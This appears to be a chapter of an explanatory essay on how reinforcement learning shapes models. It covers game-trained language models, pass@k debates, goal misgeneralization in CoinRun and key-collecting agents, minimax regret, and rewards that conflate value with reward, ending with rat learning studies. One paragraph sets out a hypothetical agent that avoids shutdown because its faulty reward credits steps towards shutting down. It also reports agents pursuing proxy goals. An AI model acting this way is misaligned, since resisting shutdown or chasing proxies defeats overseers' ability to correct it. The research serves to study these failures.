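Even a model with rich concepts may use them in ways that suit text prediction better than the user's task. In 2023, Tom McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode messages in a simple cipher that replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along in the alphabet. The rule is equally easy to follow whatever the message says, but GPT-4 was right 51 per cent of the time when the decoded message was a likely sequence of words and 13 per cent of the time when it was an unlikely one.

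This behavior makes sense for a predictor. Suppose a model's partial decoding makes a rare word three times as likely as a common one, but the common word appears a hundred times as often in similar text. Combining the two gives odds of about 33 to 1 for the common word. Choosing the common word is therefore sensible when predicting text, but it is a mistake when decoding a message that contains the rare one.

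In 2024, McCoy and colleagues tested o1, a model that OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering. It did much better overall but was still more accurate when the answer was a likely sentence. Both models are now old, so their scores don't show what current systems can do. But the results show that further training can weaken a habit learned from text prediction without removing it. Such training can also change a model's character in unintended ways.

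The tests that exposed flaws in the taxi models gave similar results for the language models of 2024. Vafa and colleagues gave them puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the whole arrangement. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often gave inconsistent answers about which further clues were allowed, scoring 0.21 out of 1 for consistency. GPT-4 could therefore solve the puzzles without consistently tracking what the clues had ruled out.

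## Language models trained on one game or on mathematics

AlphaZero's knowledge was useful only for chess, partly because its network could take only chess positions as input. A language model can read both a poker hand and an algebra problem as text, and text prediction has already given it concepts relevant to both. Rewarding such a model for one narrow task might therefore improve skills that the task doesn't involve. This has happened in several experiments, and researchers disagree about why.

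### Three-card poker and algebra

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models by having them play three simple text games against themselves: noughts and crosses, a negotiation over resources, and Kuhn poker. In Kuhn poker, which uses a three-card deck, each player stakes one chip, receives one card and may bet one more chip. The model wrote out its reasoning before each move, and the reward depended only on the result, with 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

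The main experiment used Qwen3-4B-Base, a base model with 4 billion parameters, which has learned to predict text but not yet to answer questions as an assistant. The tests outside the games were six sets of mathematics problems, one set of graduate-level science questions and one set covering many academic subjects. The average score rose from 34.0 to 43.4 per cent after training on poker alone, and to 44.5 per cent after training on all three games.

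Another copy of the model learned by imitating 25,000 winning games played by a larger model. It reached only 37.4 per cent with poker and 39.7 per cent with all three games. Liu and colleagues also trained copies against opponents that did not improve. Performance collapsed when the opponent moved at random. A copy trained against one of Google's Gemini models went from winning no games to 62.5 per cent of them, but improved less on the outside tests than the self-play model.

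Liu and colleagues suggest that the games teach reasoning steps that also work in mathematics. A player who holds the lowest card and faces a bet can compare two cases: folding loses one chip, and calling loses two. The model can also work through cases to solve an equation with an unknown exponent, by trying 0, 1, 2 and so on. In output from late in training, another language model found case-by-case analysis in 72 per cent of the game records and 71 per cent of the mathematics solutions. It found expected-value calculations in 78 per cent of the game records and 28 per cent of the solutions. The same steps appear in both, but these frequencies don't show that the steps caused the higher scores.

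The model can't have learned any algebra from Kuhn poker. The game has only 12 situations in which a player must decide, so 12 probabilities describe a complete strategy. The improvement in the model's mathematics scores must have come mainly from its earlier training, or from practice writing out reasoning and receiving a reward for the result.

Some of the improvement probably came from learning to give usable answers. Against a different Gemini model, the base model won 17.5 per cent of games of noughts and crosses, while a program that moved at random won 24.5 per cent. In Pig Dice, a game that none of the models trained on, the base model won 0.2 per cent of games. After training on noughts and crosses alone, it won 97.6 per cent, the same as a version that had received ordinary instruction training. Noughts and crosses probably teaches little about dice, but it could easily teach a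 model to make valid moves. The gains on the outside tests were also much smaller for a model that had already learned to answer questions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 2.0 points, compared with 8 to 10.5 points for the three base models.

*GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a successor to SPIRAL, tested whether training on games improves reasoning more than training on other problems. It fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on equal amounts of text written by a larger model as it played games or solved other reasoning problems. The average score on 13 reasoning tests rose from 45.5 to 60.6 per cent with text from SPIRAL's three games, and to 60.8 with text from the other problems. With 26 newly invented games added, it reached 62.5. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from the larger model's way of reasoning, although a greater variety of games helped a little. Reinforcement learning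 through self-play then raised the average to 64.9.

### A snake on a grid

Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Play to Generalize*, started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that accepts pictures as well as text and had already been trained to follow instructions. In their version of the arcade game Snake, two snakes compete for apples on a 10-by-10 board. Given a position, the model had to name the best and worst next moves. It received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0.1 for using the right format.

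After 36,000 examples, the average over three groups of visual tests rose from 49.1 to 62.3 per cent. About 70 per cent of the gain came from arithmetic questions about pictures of simple objects, where the score rose from 54.9 to 82.6. Geometry rose from 44.8 to 55.0, and other mathematics only from 47.7 to 49.4. The training prompts also advised the model to calculate distances on the grid, so the game training included some mathematics. Without this advice, the average was 59.5.

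As a control, Xie and colleagues replaced the correct moves with random ones. The average stayed at 49.4, so merely practising on Snake positions was not enough to raise it. When they used the same game data for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers, the average fell to 47.2.

But the largest gain was not specific to Snake. Other researchers had trained a model from the same starting point with rewards for solving mathematics problems, and it scored 79.3 on the arithmetic questions. Xie and colleagues report that their model, trained on Snake and a second game, beat the mathematics-trained model by 28.7 points on geometry. The margin comes from one test, where the mathematics-trained model scored 3.8 per cent and the original model 45.6. On the other geometry test, the mathematics-trained model did slightly better. Its low score seems more likely to reflect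 a problem with the form of its answers than a loss of geometrical knowledge.

A newer comparison is more favourable to games. In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) used rewards to train Qwen3.5-4B on 100 games, then tested it on a separate set of reasoning problems. It scored 63.5 per cent, higher than the original model and the versions trained on mathematics or on code. The researchers take this as evidence that practice at games can transfer better than practice at mathematics or code.

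### What training on mathematics did to other skills

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 existing models tuned for reasoning. Most of those that did well in mathematics failed to carry their gains over to other subjects. Models tuned by reinforcement learning carried over more of their gains than those tuned by supervised fine-tuning, but the models also differed in size, data and design.

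To isolate the effect of the training method, Huan and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems. In supervised fine-tuning, a larger model wrote solutions, and the copy learned to reproduce the solutions that reached the right answer. In reinforcement learning, the copy wrote its own solutions and received a reward when the answer was right. "Other reasoning" below covers science, coding, planning and medical questions, and "non-reasoning" covers tasks such as following instructions and answering questions in conversation. The figures are average percentages.

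| Training | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Non-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but its four scores average 51.0.)

One example suggests how supervised fine-tuning caused so much damage. When asked to write an email resigning from a job, the supervised model filled its response with words like "Hmm" and "Wait", which fit working through a hard equation better than writing a short letter. Reinforcement learning changed the model's choice of words far less, probably because it strengthens or weakens solutions that the model itself wrote, whereas supervised fine-tuning trains the model towards text it might never have written.

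The average makes the transfer to other reasoning tasks look more impressive than it is. About two thirds of reinforcement learning's gain on these tasks comes from the planning test, where it raised the score from 10.7 to 65.4. Supervised fine-tuning on the larger model's solutions raised it to 68.6, or to 69.3 when the solutions left out that model's extended thinking. Such large gains from very different kinds of training suggest that the base model had mainly lacked a suitable way of answering.

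In Huan and colleagues' experiment, supervised fine-tuning improved other kinds of reasoning, as it did in SPIRAL and GameSmith, so their results do not show that it always prevents transfer. The drops in performance were on tasks that need little reasoning, which the other two studies mostly did not test.

### One attempt or many

If reinforcement learning works on solutions that the model already writes, it may only make good solutions more frequent. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that it succeeds at least once is

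1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a test has ten problems. The base model has a 0.4 probability of solving each of six problems on a given attempt, and a 0.05 probability for each of the other four. Training makes the model more reliable on the six, raising the probability to 0.9, but leaves it unable to solve the other four. With one attempt per problem, the base model solves 26 per cent of the test on average and the trained model 54 per cent. The base model overtakes the trained one at five attempts per problem, and with 100 it almost certainly solves all ten at least once, while the trained model can solve at most six.

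Yue and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models on mathematics, coding and visual problems when each had one attempt, but the base models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results.

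A model with many attempts might reach the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved in one of the mathematics sets. For 24 of the 25 that the base model had solved, it had written at least one valid solution. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the coding results, because a program has to pass a series of tests. On two competition problems, the base model was fairly likely to write the same solutions as the trained model. By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's solutions beat the base model at every number of attempts.

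This supports the view that reward brings out ability the model already has, at least with the training methods of early 2025. Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would change the result. The pattern appeared again in *What Broke & Why* (2026), where reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-14B's score with one attempt by 2.1 points but lowered its score with 64 attempts from 66.7 to 63.3 per cent.

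### Can reward add ability?

One reason for the limit is in the update rule. Many current algorithms sample a group of solutions to each problem and compare each solution's reward with the group's average:

A = (r − r̄) / (σ + ε)

Here r is the solution's reward, r̄ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A determines how strongly training reinforces the solution. If every attempt at a problem fails, every r is 0, so every A is 0 and the problem has no effect on training, however useful its solution would be.

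Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to get around this. In each of three rounds, they found problems that the model solved rarely or not at all in 256 attempts, and trained it on a stronger model's solutions to 20 of them. They then continued reinforcement learning on a wider set of problems. Averaged over five starting models, the score with 256 attempts rose by 9.8 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The method expanded what the models could solve, but the stronger model's solutions may have supplied some of the new ideas. Cai and colleagues also cite earlier work finding that longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning can expand ability without such help.

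Other 2026 results rely on reward alone:

- *KARL* (2026) trained a model to find and use information over many steps. With two attempts, the trained model did better than the base model did with 16.
- *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) changed the objective itself. The trained model solved three competition problems that neither the base model nor a conventionally trained one solved, using solutions that both would have been very unlikely to write.
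- *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied rewards directly to a model that had only learned to predict text, and its scores rose with both one attempt and 32. When the model had first studied worked solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning mainly made it more reliable.

These findings weaken the claim that reward can never add ability, but none settles the question. Sixteen or 32 attempts may be too few, since Yue and colleagues' base models sometimes needed hundreds to catch up, and three problems are a small sample.

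The dispute is also partly about what counts as a new ability. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) counts an ability as new only if the base model could never solve the problem, in any number of attempts. But language models give nearly every possible text some probability, so hardly anything would meet this standard. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and the base model gets each one right with probability 0.3. It will solve the whole problem about six times in a million attempts. If training raises the probability for each step to 0.95, the model will solve it about 60 per cent of the time. For practical purposes, the ability to solve the problem is then new, even though the base model could already get each step right some of the time.

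This only works if the model can combine the steps, and the evidence is mixed. In *OMEGA* (2025), models learned pairs of mathematical skills separately but usually failed when a problem required both. Their accuracy on problems that needed a new strategy stayed near zero. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning could teach a model to solve problems with three to five parts, but only if the model had first seen examples of two-part problems. Without those examples, it made no progress even though it had the separate skills. *Select and Improve* notes that an earlier study found the opposite.

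Training directly on combinations seems to work better. In *Composition-RL* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model trained on two-part problems scored 69.4 per cent on three-part problems, compared with 40.3 per cent for one trained only on the original problems. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) found that models rewarded for reaching a target number by arithmetic later solved longer problems and used arrangements of operations they had not practised. The most convincing examples of added ability therefore come from tasks that require new combinations, and a hand of Kuhn poker requires very few.

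### Controls that would separate the explanations

Training a language model on a game could improve its mathematics in at least three ways: the game and mathematics may share reasoning steps, the model may make better use of concepts it already has, or it may give longer and better-formatted answers. All three could happen at once, so a higher score after training isn't enough to tell which of them contributed.

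Researchers could test the effect of format by keeping the game and the reward for a valid answer but awarding wins at random. Xie and colleagues' random labels came close to this, and their result suggests that format alone does not explain the Snake gains. It is weaker evidence about length, because random labels do not reward a model for reasoning longer. Length can matter. In one version of SPIRAL with a less stable algorithm, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its mathematics score fell from 35 to 12 per cent. Researchers could control for length directly by rewarding another copy of the model for writing equally long reasoning, whatever the result of the game.

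If shared steps are responsible, different games should help with different problems, and researchers should be able to predict which. Xie and colleagues found some evidence of this. Snake helped most with coordinates and algebraic expressions, while a game about rotated objects helped more with angles and lengths. But the models trained on the two games had almost the same overall mathematics scores, 49.4 and 49.3, so these differences largely cancelled out.

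To find out whether the model already had the relevant concepts before training, researchers could show the base model examples of the required format, then give both the base and trained versions many attempts at each problem and compare the results. They could also probe both versions for a mathematical concept. If the probe detects the concept equally well in both, but only the trained version solves the problem, training has probably improved how the model uses the concept.

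The remaining control is a network with random parameters, trained on the same text version of Kuhn poker until it plays well. Testing it on algebra straight away would be uninformative, because it would fail every test for not having learned what the words meant. A fairer test would train both this network and one that had never played poker on mathematical text, and measure whether the network trained on poker learned faster. Any advantage would have to come from the game. If there were none, the 9.4 points that Qwen3-4B-Base gained from poker would depend on what that model had learned from predicting text.

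## Keys pursued for their own sake in a maze of chests

AlphaZero values its queen highly but gives it up when that wins the game, so the high estimate did not become a drive to keep the queen. A simpler agent kept pursuing something after it stopped being useful. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained this agent in mazes that contained keys and chests. When the agent walked over a key, the key went into an inventory shown in the top right corner of the screen. If it reached a chest while holding at least one key, the chest opened and used up a key. The agent received a reward for each chest it opened and none for collecting keys.

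The agent trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, then was tested under the same rules and reward in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. In the test mazes, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them could never open anything. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys in the inventory display while chests in the maze stayed shut.

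The hoarding looks like a drive, because the agent found its way to keys through unfamiliar mazes rather than repeating a fixed route, and the surplus keys only delayed its reward. Its attempts to reach the inventory display are stranger, but they are weaker evidence because the network saw only the current screen and couldn't remember that earlier attempts had failed. Langosco and colleagues describe the hoarding as routine but don't report how often either behaviour occurred.

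### How a key could keep its value

One possible explanation is that keys gain value during training because they lead to chests. Reinforcement learning has to strengthen the early steps that lead to a later reward, and it usually discounts the reward for each step of delay. Suppose a chest is worth 1, the agent opens it three steps after taking a key, and the discount factor is 0.9. Taking the key is then worth 0.9³, or about 0.73. Once the network has learned this estimate, training can strengthen key-taking before the agent has opened any chest.

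In a test maze with 10 keys and 3 chests, the first three keys are as useful as before, but the fourth is worth 0 because there is no chest left for it to open. A network that has stored "key = 0.73" will seek it anyway. If the detour takes six steps, any chests the agent opens afterwards are worth only 53 per cent (0.9⁶) of what they would have been.

The network could have stored a better rule, such as "a key is worth 0.73 if there are more closed chests than keys in the inventory, and otherwise 0". But both rules give the same value in every training situation, so the better one would not have scored higher. In a maze with n keys and 2n chests, an agent that has opened m chests holds at most n − m keys, while 2n − m chests are still closed, so the closed chests always outnumber the keys it holds by at least n.

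The experiment does not show that this happened. Langosco and colleagues used an algorithm that trains a *critic*, which estimates value, together with an *actor*, which chooses moves. A stored value for keys would be in the critic, and the actor, which controls behaviour after training, would have learned only a tendency to approach keys. The discount factor was 0.999, so a six-step detour reduced later rewards by just 0.6 per cent. Even in a maze with surplus keys, training would have put little pressure on the agent to leave them alone.

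### Stored and recomputed values

An agent that recomputed the value of a key from a model of the maze would not make this mistake. Before fetching the fourth key, it would compare the plans with and without it. Both open the same three chests, but fetching the key takes longer and leaves one key unused. The fourth key adds nothing, because each new calculation values a key only for opening chests.

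Recomputing takes more work because the agent has to search through possible plans, whereas a stored value or tendency needs only one pass through the network. If the world stays as it was in training, the stored version may be almost as good. Recomputing also needs an accurate model, and most planners can't search to the end, so they rely on stored estimates where the search stops. A planner that stopped searching just after the agent took the fourth key, and used the value 0.73 there, would hoard keys too.

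In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained agents to collect apples while monsters chased them. Each shield protected an agent from one monster but earned no reward. One agent trained only on 25-step games, in which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step games, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples.

The agent pursued shields less than it would have if it always preferred them to apples, so it had partly learned when they were useful. Another agent, trained on 100-step games that included periods without monsters, collected shields at about the same rate as a random agent once the monsters were gone. Training never rewarded either agent for collecting a shield. The difference came from whether training included situations in which shields were useless.

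### Running past the coin

CoinRun, another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, is similar, but the agent needs nothing like a key to get the reward. In this platform game, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin worth a reward of 10. In training, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

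A key causes a chest to open, but the end of the level was only correlated with the reward, because the designers had always put the coin there. A planner that knows chests earn the reward can recompute the value of a key and leave it alone when it's no longer useful. If a planner has instead learned that the end of the level earns the reward, it will still head there when the coin is elsewhere, because recomputing values doesn't correct a mistaken idea of what earns reward.

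Langosco and colleagues also found that their agent's actor and critic had learned different correlates. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers let the agent pass through the end wall, the critic gave its highest value to the position just before the wall. An actor that followed the critic would have stayed there, but this one went through the wall and kept moving right all 114 times it got that far.

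In a third experiment, much like the imagined maze with red doors, the researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line. When it then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it went to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. The training reward had been consistent with pursuing either colour or shape.

More varied training can separate a correlate from the reward. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm and found that varying the coin's position only within the last 20 per cent of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere in a level. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese near the top right corner of a maze, it continued to rely on location until the cheese could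 appear in quite a large area.

### How often an agent hits the coin by accident

An agent that only runs right will still hit some coins, so a success rate alone makes it hard to tell whether an agent is seeking the coin. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, tested a conventionally trained agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins, and it got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them. A simple program that cycled between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right got it in 55.50 per cent.

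The difference of 3.63 points is probably too large to be chance, but the trained agent may simply have been better at avoiding monsters and lava. Its behaviour in one level was more informative than the score, because it kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin was in plain view behind it.

Shah and colleagues used a better baseline by testing the same trained agent with the coin made invisible, which removed only its ability to see the coin and left its skill unchanged. Its reward stayed almost the same. Langosco and colleagues made a similar comparison and found that their agent missed the coin less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, so the coin may have had a small influence on its behaviour.

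The choice of baseline can also affect how good a remedy looks. Armstrong and colleagues developed an algorithm that used images from the new levels, without reward information, to form two guesses about what earned the reward. A person then chose between them. The resulting agent got the coin in 71.70 per cent of levels, about a fifth more often than the conventional agent. It beat the simple program by 16.2 percentage points, more than four times the conventional agent's margin over that program. The comparison with the simple program is fairer if coins collected by accident don't count, but outsiders can't easily check the result because the algorithm is proprietary.

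### Searching for levels with high regret

Designers can add varied levels only if they can think of them. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, proposed leaving the search to a second algorithm, the adversary. It looks for levels where the agent has high *regret*, which for a policy π in a level θ is

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

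Here V is the expected return (the total discounted reward), and the maximum is over all policies π′. An agent that fetches seven useless keys before opening three chests has higher regret than one that goes to the chests as soon as it has three keys.

Ordinary training maximises the average return over a fixed mix of levels. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1, and pursuing keys differs from pursuing chests in only 1 per cent of the levels. A policy that fails completely in those levels loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average can therefore produce a policy that collects keys for their own sake. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that this can happen whenever such levels are rare enough, but they did not prove that it will happen.

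The proposed alternative is to train the agent to minimise its regret while an adversary chooses the levels where that regret is highest. If the agent can see which level it is in, some policy is optimal in every level, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is 0. A policy with worst-case regret of at most 0.01 can lose no more than 0.01 in any level, however rare the level was in the original mix. The proof assumes that the adversary can reach the revealing levels and that the reward is correct there.

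In experiments on small grid worlds, most levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, and the rare ones had 10 keys and 3 chests. With ordinary training, the agent pursued the wrong goal unless the rare levels made up at least about 10 per cent of the training levels. The threshold was about the same for a mouse whose cheese was usually in a corner of the maze, and about 1 per cent when the cheese was usually on a dish.

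The regret-based methods kept a store of high-regret levels and returned to them more often. The most flexible method also edited stored levels to produce similar ones. When it was given the exact best return for each level, it remained robust in all three environments, even when rare levels made up only one in 100,000 of the original mix.

The best return is usually unknown in practice, so the researchers also tried estimating it as the highest return the agent had ever achieved in that level. Suppose a level has three chests and the agent opens one, the most it has ever opened there. The estimated regret is zero even though the agent is missing two chests, so the adversary has no incentive to choose the level again. With this estimate, the most flexible method did worse than ordinary training in the keys and chests environment. Chests are scarce in the revealing levels, so an agent rarely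 opens many of them by luck, and the estimate is least reliable in the levels the adversary most needs to find.

### A language model and a useless key

A language model agent may pursue keys because of what it learned from text. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a maze and asked it to choose one move at a time, reaching a goal in as few steps as possible. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs.

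The researchers then removed the door but left the key. The model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs. About 97 per cent of its moves were optimal. Of the rest, 75 per cent were towards the key, though some wrong moves would go that way by chance.

In another maze, two equally short paths led to the goal, and a useless key was on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of runs. An agent that ignored keys and had no other preference between the paths would pick it up in at most about half. The model reached the goal in 71.4 per cent of runs with the key and 75.5 per cent without it. Arghal and colleagues conclude that the bias towards keys lowered the model's success, but with about 100 runs of each kind, the difference could easily be due to chance.

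They conjecture that the model associates keys with progress in games and does not always suppress this association in favour of the goal in its instructions. The wording of the instructions could also be responsible, since they explained how keys and doors work and stressed that the agent must pick up the key before it can open a door. A model that followed this advice carelessly might fetch a key when there was no door. Removing the advice, or calling the key a spoon, would help to distinguish the two explanations. Because the experiment did not train the model, it can't show whether a reward for something else created the attraction to keys, as one apparently did in Langosco and colleagues' mazes.

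### When the reward itself mixes means with ends

In Langosco and colleagues' experiments, the reward was correct, but the agent learned the wrong goal from it. A reward function can also be wrong itself because it treats a means as an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives a three-state example in which a slight error of this kind leads to the worst possible result.

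The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where the reward is 0. When it tries to leave, it has only a small probability ε at each step of reaching the instrumental state, where the reward is −1. There it can stay or move on to the terminal goal, which gives a large reward M and sends it back to the common state. If ε is 0.01 and M is 100, an optimal policy takes 102 steps on average to complete a round and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step.

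The instrumental state's value, which counts the rewards still to come, is about 97 higher than the common state's, because the reward of 100 is only one step away. Marklund and colleagues say that a faulty reward function r̂ conflates reward with value if, apart from changes of scale or the addition of a constant,

r̂ = (1 − β) r + β V

where r is the true reward, V is the value under the best policy, and β is the degree of conflation, greater than 0 and at most 1.

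Suppose β is 0.05, and value is measured relative to the common state. The faulty reward for the instrumental state is then 0.95 × (−1) + 0.05 × 97, or about 3.9. Under this reward, the agent earns about 3.9 per step by staying there and about 1.02 per step by going round. An agent that maximises the faulty reward therefore stays for ever, and its true reward is −1 per step. With these numbers, any β above about 0.02 has the same effect. Marklund and colleagues proved that for any minimum degree of conflation, a large enough M and a small enough ε lead to this result.

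Two features of the environment make it so sensitive. The agent can't collect the large reward often, and it can repeatedly visit a state that has high value but gives much less than the average reward. An ordinary key in Langosco and colleagues' maze doesn't allow repeated visits, because it disappears when the agent takes it, so hoarding ends when the keys run out. The keys in the inventory display did not run out, because the agent could never reach them.

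People can introduce this error when they write a reward by hand. In a 1998 experiment, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for moving closer to a goal, and it learned to circle the goal without arriving. A reward model can also learn the error from people's choices. If Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, she may like vegetables better, or she may dislike them but want to stay healthy. A common method asks people to compare short clips of behaviour and assumes they choose by the reward within each clip, but people also consider what is likely to follow.

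Marklund and colleagues proved that if the clips are single steps from the same starting state and people take the value of the resulting state into account, the learned reward equals the value plus a constant. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value. Value seems to have entered the learned reward in a 2018 study by Borja Ibarz and colleagues, who trained agents on Atari games. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent must climb a ladder to reach a key. The reward model rewarded the agent for reaching the top of the ladder, and the agent stayed there indefinitely.

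The same reasoning suggests how an agent could come to avoid being switched off for a different reason from the one Omohundro gives. Marklund and colleagues imagine an agent whose user wants it to shut down, and whose faulty reward gives credit for steps towards shutting down. The agent could then get more reward by repeating those steps than by shutting down. This case is hypothetical, and their theorem about slight conflation covers only the three-state example. They also expect their exact definition to be too strict for real reward models, so the theorem can't be used to estimate how often the problem occurs.

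### An error in the reward or in what was learned

Researchers can often tell the two kinds of error apart by scoring the bad behaviour with the training reward. The agent that collected surplus keys delayed its reward and sometimes missed it. Its reward was correct, and the fault was in what it had learned. An agent at the top of the ladder gets a high score because its reward model is wrong, so researchers can detect the error only by comparing the score with what people wanted.

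The two errors also need different remedies. More training on mazes with surplus keys should teach an agent to leave them alone, but more training with a faulty reward would only make it better at staying in the instrumental state. Minimax regret would not help with a faulty reward either, because the adversary calculates regret from that reward and would measure no regret for an agent that never left the state. The two errors can also occur in sequence when the reward comes from another network. If a reward model learns to give credit for keys when people care only about chests, the next system is trained on a faulty reward.

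Designers can safely reward progress toward a goal if they deduct the same amount for moving away from it. A cyclist rewarded this way gains nothing by riding in circles. In 1999, Andrew Ng and colleagues described a general form of such rewards that leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Designers reward progress because frequent rewards speed up learning. For the same reason, reward functions that researchers evolve by simulated selection often include rewards for means to a goal.

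## Rats, simulated evolution and the use of drives

Animals eat, drink and explore without working out how doing so helps their genes. They also learn things that bring them no obvious reward. In 1930, the psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik put hungry rats into a maze with 14 choice points, once a day for 17 days. One group always found food at the end, another never did, and a third found it only from the eleventh day on.

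The rats fed in the maze every day made steadily fewer wrong turns, while the other two groups improved only a little in the first ten days. But on day 12, after a single meal in the maze, the late-fed rats did as well as the rats fed daily, according to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, a textbook summary of the data.

A rat cannot learn 14 turns from one meal. Tolman and Honzik concluded that the rats had already learned the layout and began to use it when they had a reason to. Psychologists call this *latent learning*. A learner that changed only in response to food would have learned nothing during those ten days, much as a network scored only on paperclips learns nothing from a dog that never affects the paperclips.

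### Hull's habits

Tolman's main opponent, Clark Hull, tried to explain learning without maps or expectations. He used "drive" for a state of bodily need such as hunger, which is different from a tendency that outlasts its usefulness. Goodman (2021), in *Place vs. Response Learning*, gives the example of a hungry rat that hears a tone, presses a lever and receives food. Eating reduces the rat's hunger, and this strengthens the link between the tone and the press. In simplified form, Hull's formula for the strength of a response was

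E = D × H

where D is the current drive and H is the strength of the habit. A strong habit can therefore produce the response even when the rat is only slightly hungry.

On this account, the late-fed rats should have formed few useful habits in ten days without food, then improved gradually once food arrived. Their sudden improvement counts against that version of the theory. Hull later added a term for incentive, which allows another explanation. The unfed rats improved slightly, so something other than food may have rewarded them, perhaps being lifted out of the maze at the end. Such small rewards could have built up the habits, and the food could then have made the rats keener to act on them.

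Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, reviewed 48 introductory psychology textbooks and objected to the common claim that these experiments prove reinforcement unnecessary, and to the claim that only a mental map can explain the results. Hugh Blodgett had reported a similar effect in 1929, but later attempts to reproduce it had mixed success.

Tolman's laboratory then built a cross-shaped maze to compare maps with habits directly. In one task, the food stayed in the same place while the rats started from opposite arms, so they had to turn left on some trials and right on others. In the other, the food moved so that the same turn always led to it. The rats learned the first task much faster, but other laboratories often found the reverse. Goodman concludes that rats can learn both ways, and that which one dominates depends partly on the amount of training and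 what the rats can see around the maze. Place learning relies mainly on the hippocampus, and turn learning mainly on the dorsolateral striatum.

Tolman also reported in 1946 that rats could take a new shortcut when he blocked the familiar path, which looks like better evidence of a map than a fall in errors. But Kim points out in *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps* that several later studies failed to replicate this. Delmore (2025) argues in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps* that Tolman was continuing a dispute within behaviourism, the attempt to build psychology on observable behaviour, rather than rejecting it. The 1930 experiment is still good evidence that the rats had learned something useful before they found any food, but it can't establish that they had learned a map.

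According to *Humans have a basic physical and psychological need to move the body*, psychologists sidelined Hull's theory of reward mainly because consuming something does not always reduce the desire for it. In 1950, Fred Sheffield and Thornton Roby found that hungry rats would learn to obtain saccharin, which has the sweet taste that signals nourishment but no food value.

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, revived part of the theory by combining it with reinforcement learning. If D measures how far the body is from its ideal state, the reward for an action is

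r = D(before) − D(after)

If a pellet takes a rat from 10 units away from its ideal bodily state to 8, the reward is 2. Hull's theory could not explain why the rat comes to value a light that comes on before the pellet, because the light doesn't change the rat's body. In the revised theory, the rat learns that the light predicts a reward of 2, and the light gains value in the same way as a key that leads to a chest.

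### Feedback within a lifetime

Natural selection favours whatever increases the number of surviving descendants. A rat's brain rewards sweetness rather than offspring because an animal can learn only from consequences that reach it while it is alive. If its choice of nest affects how many grandchildren it has, that result usually comes after its death. Selection can still act on the result, because rats whose brains reward them for choosing safe nests leave more descendants, who inherit the same kind of brain.

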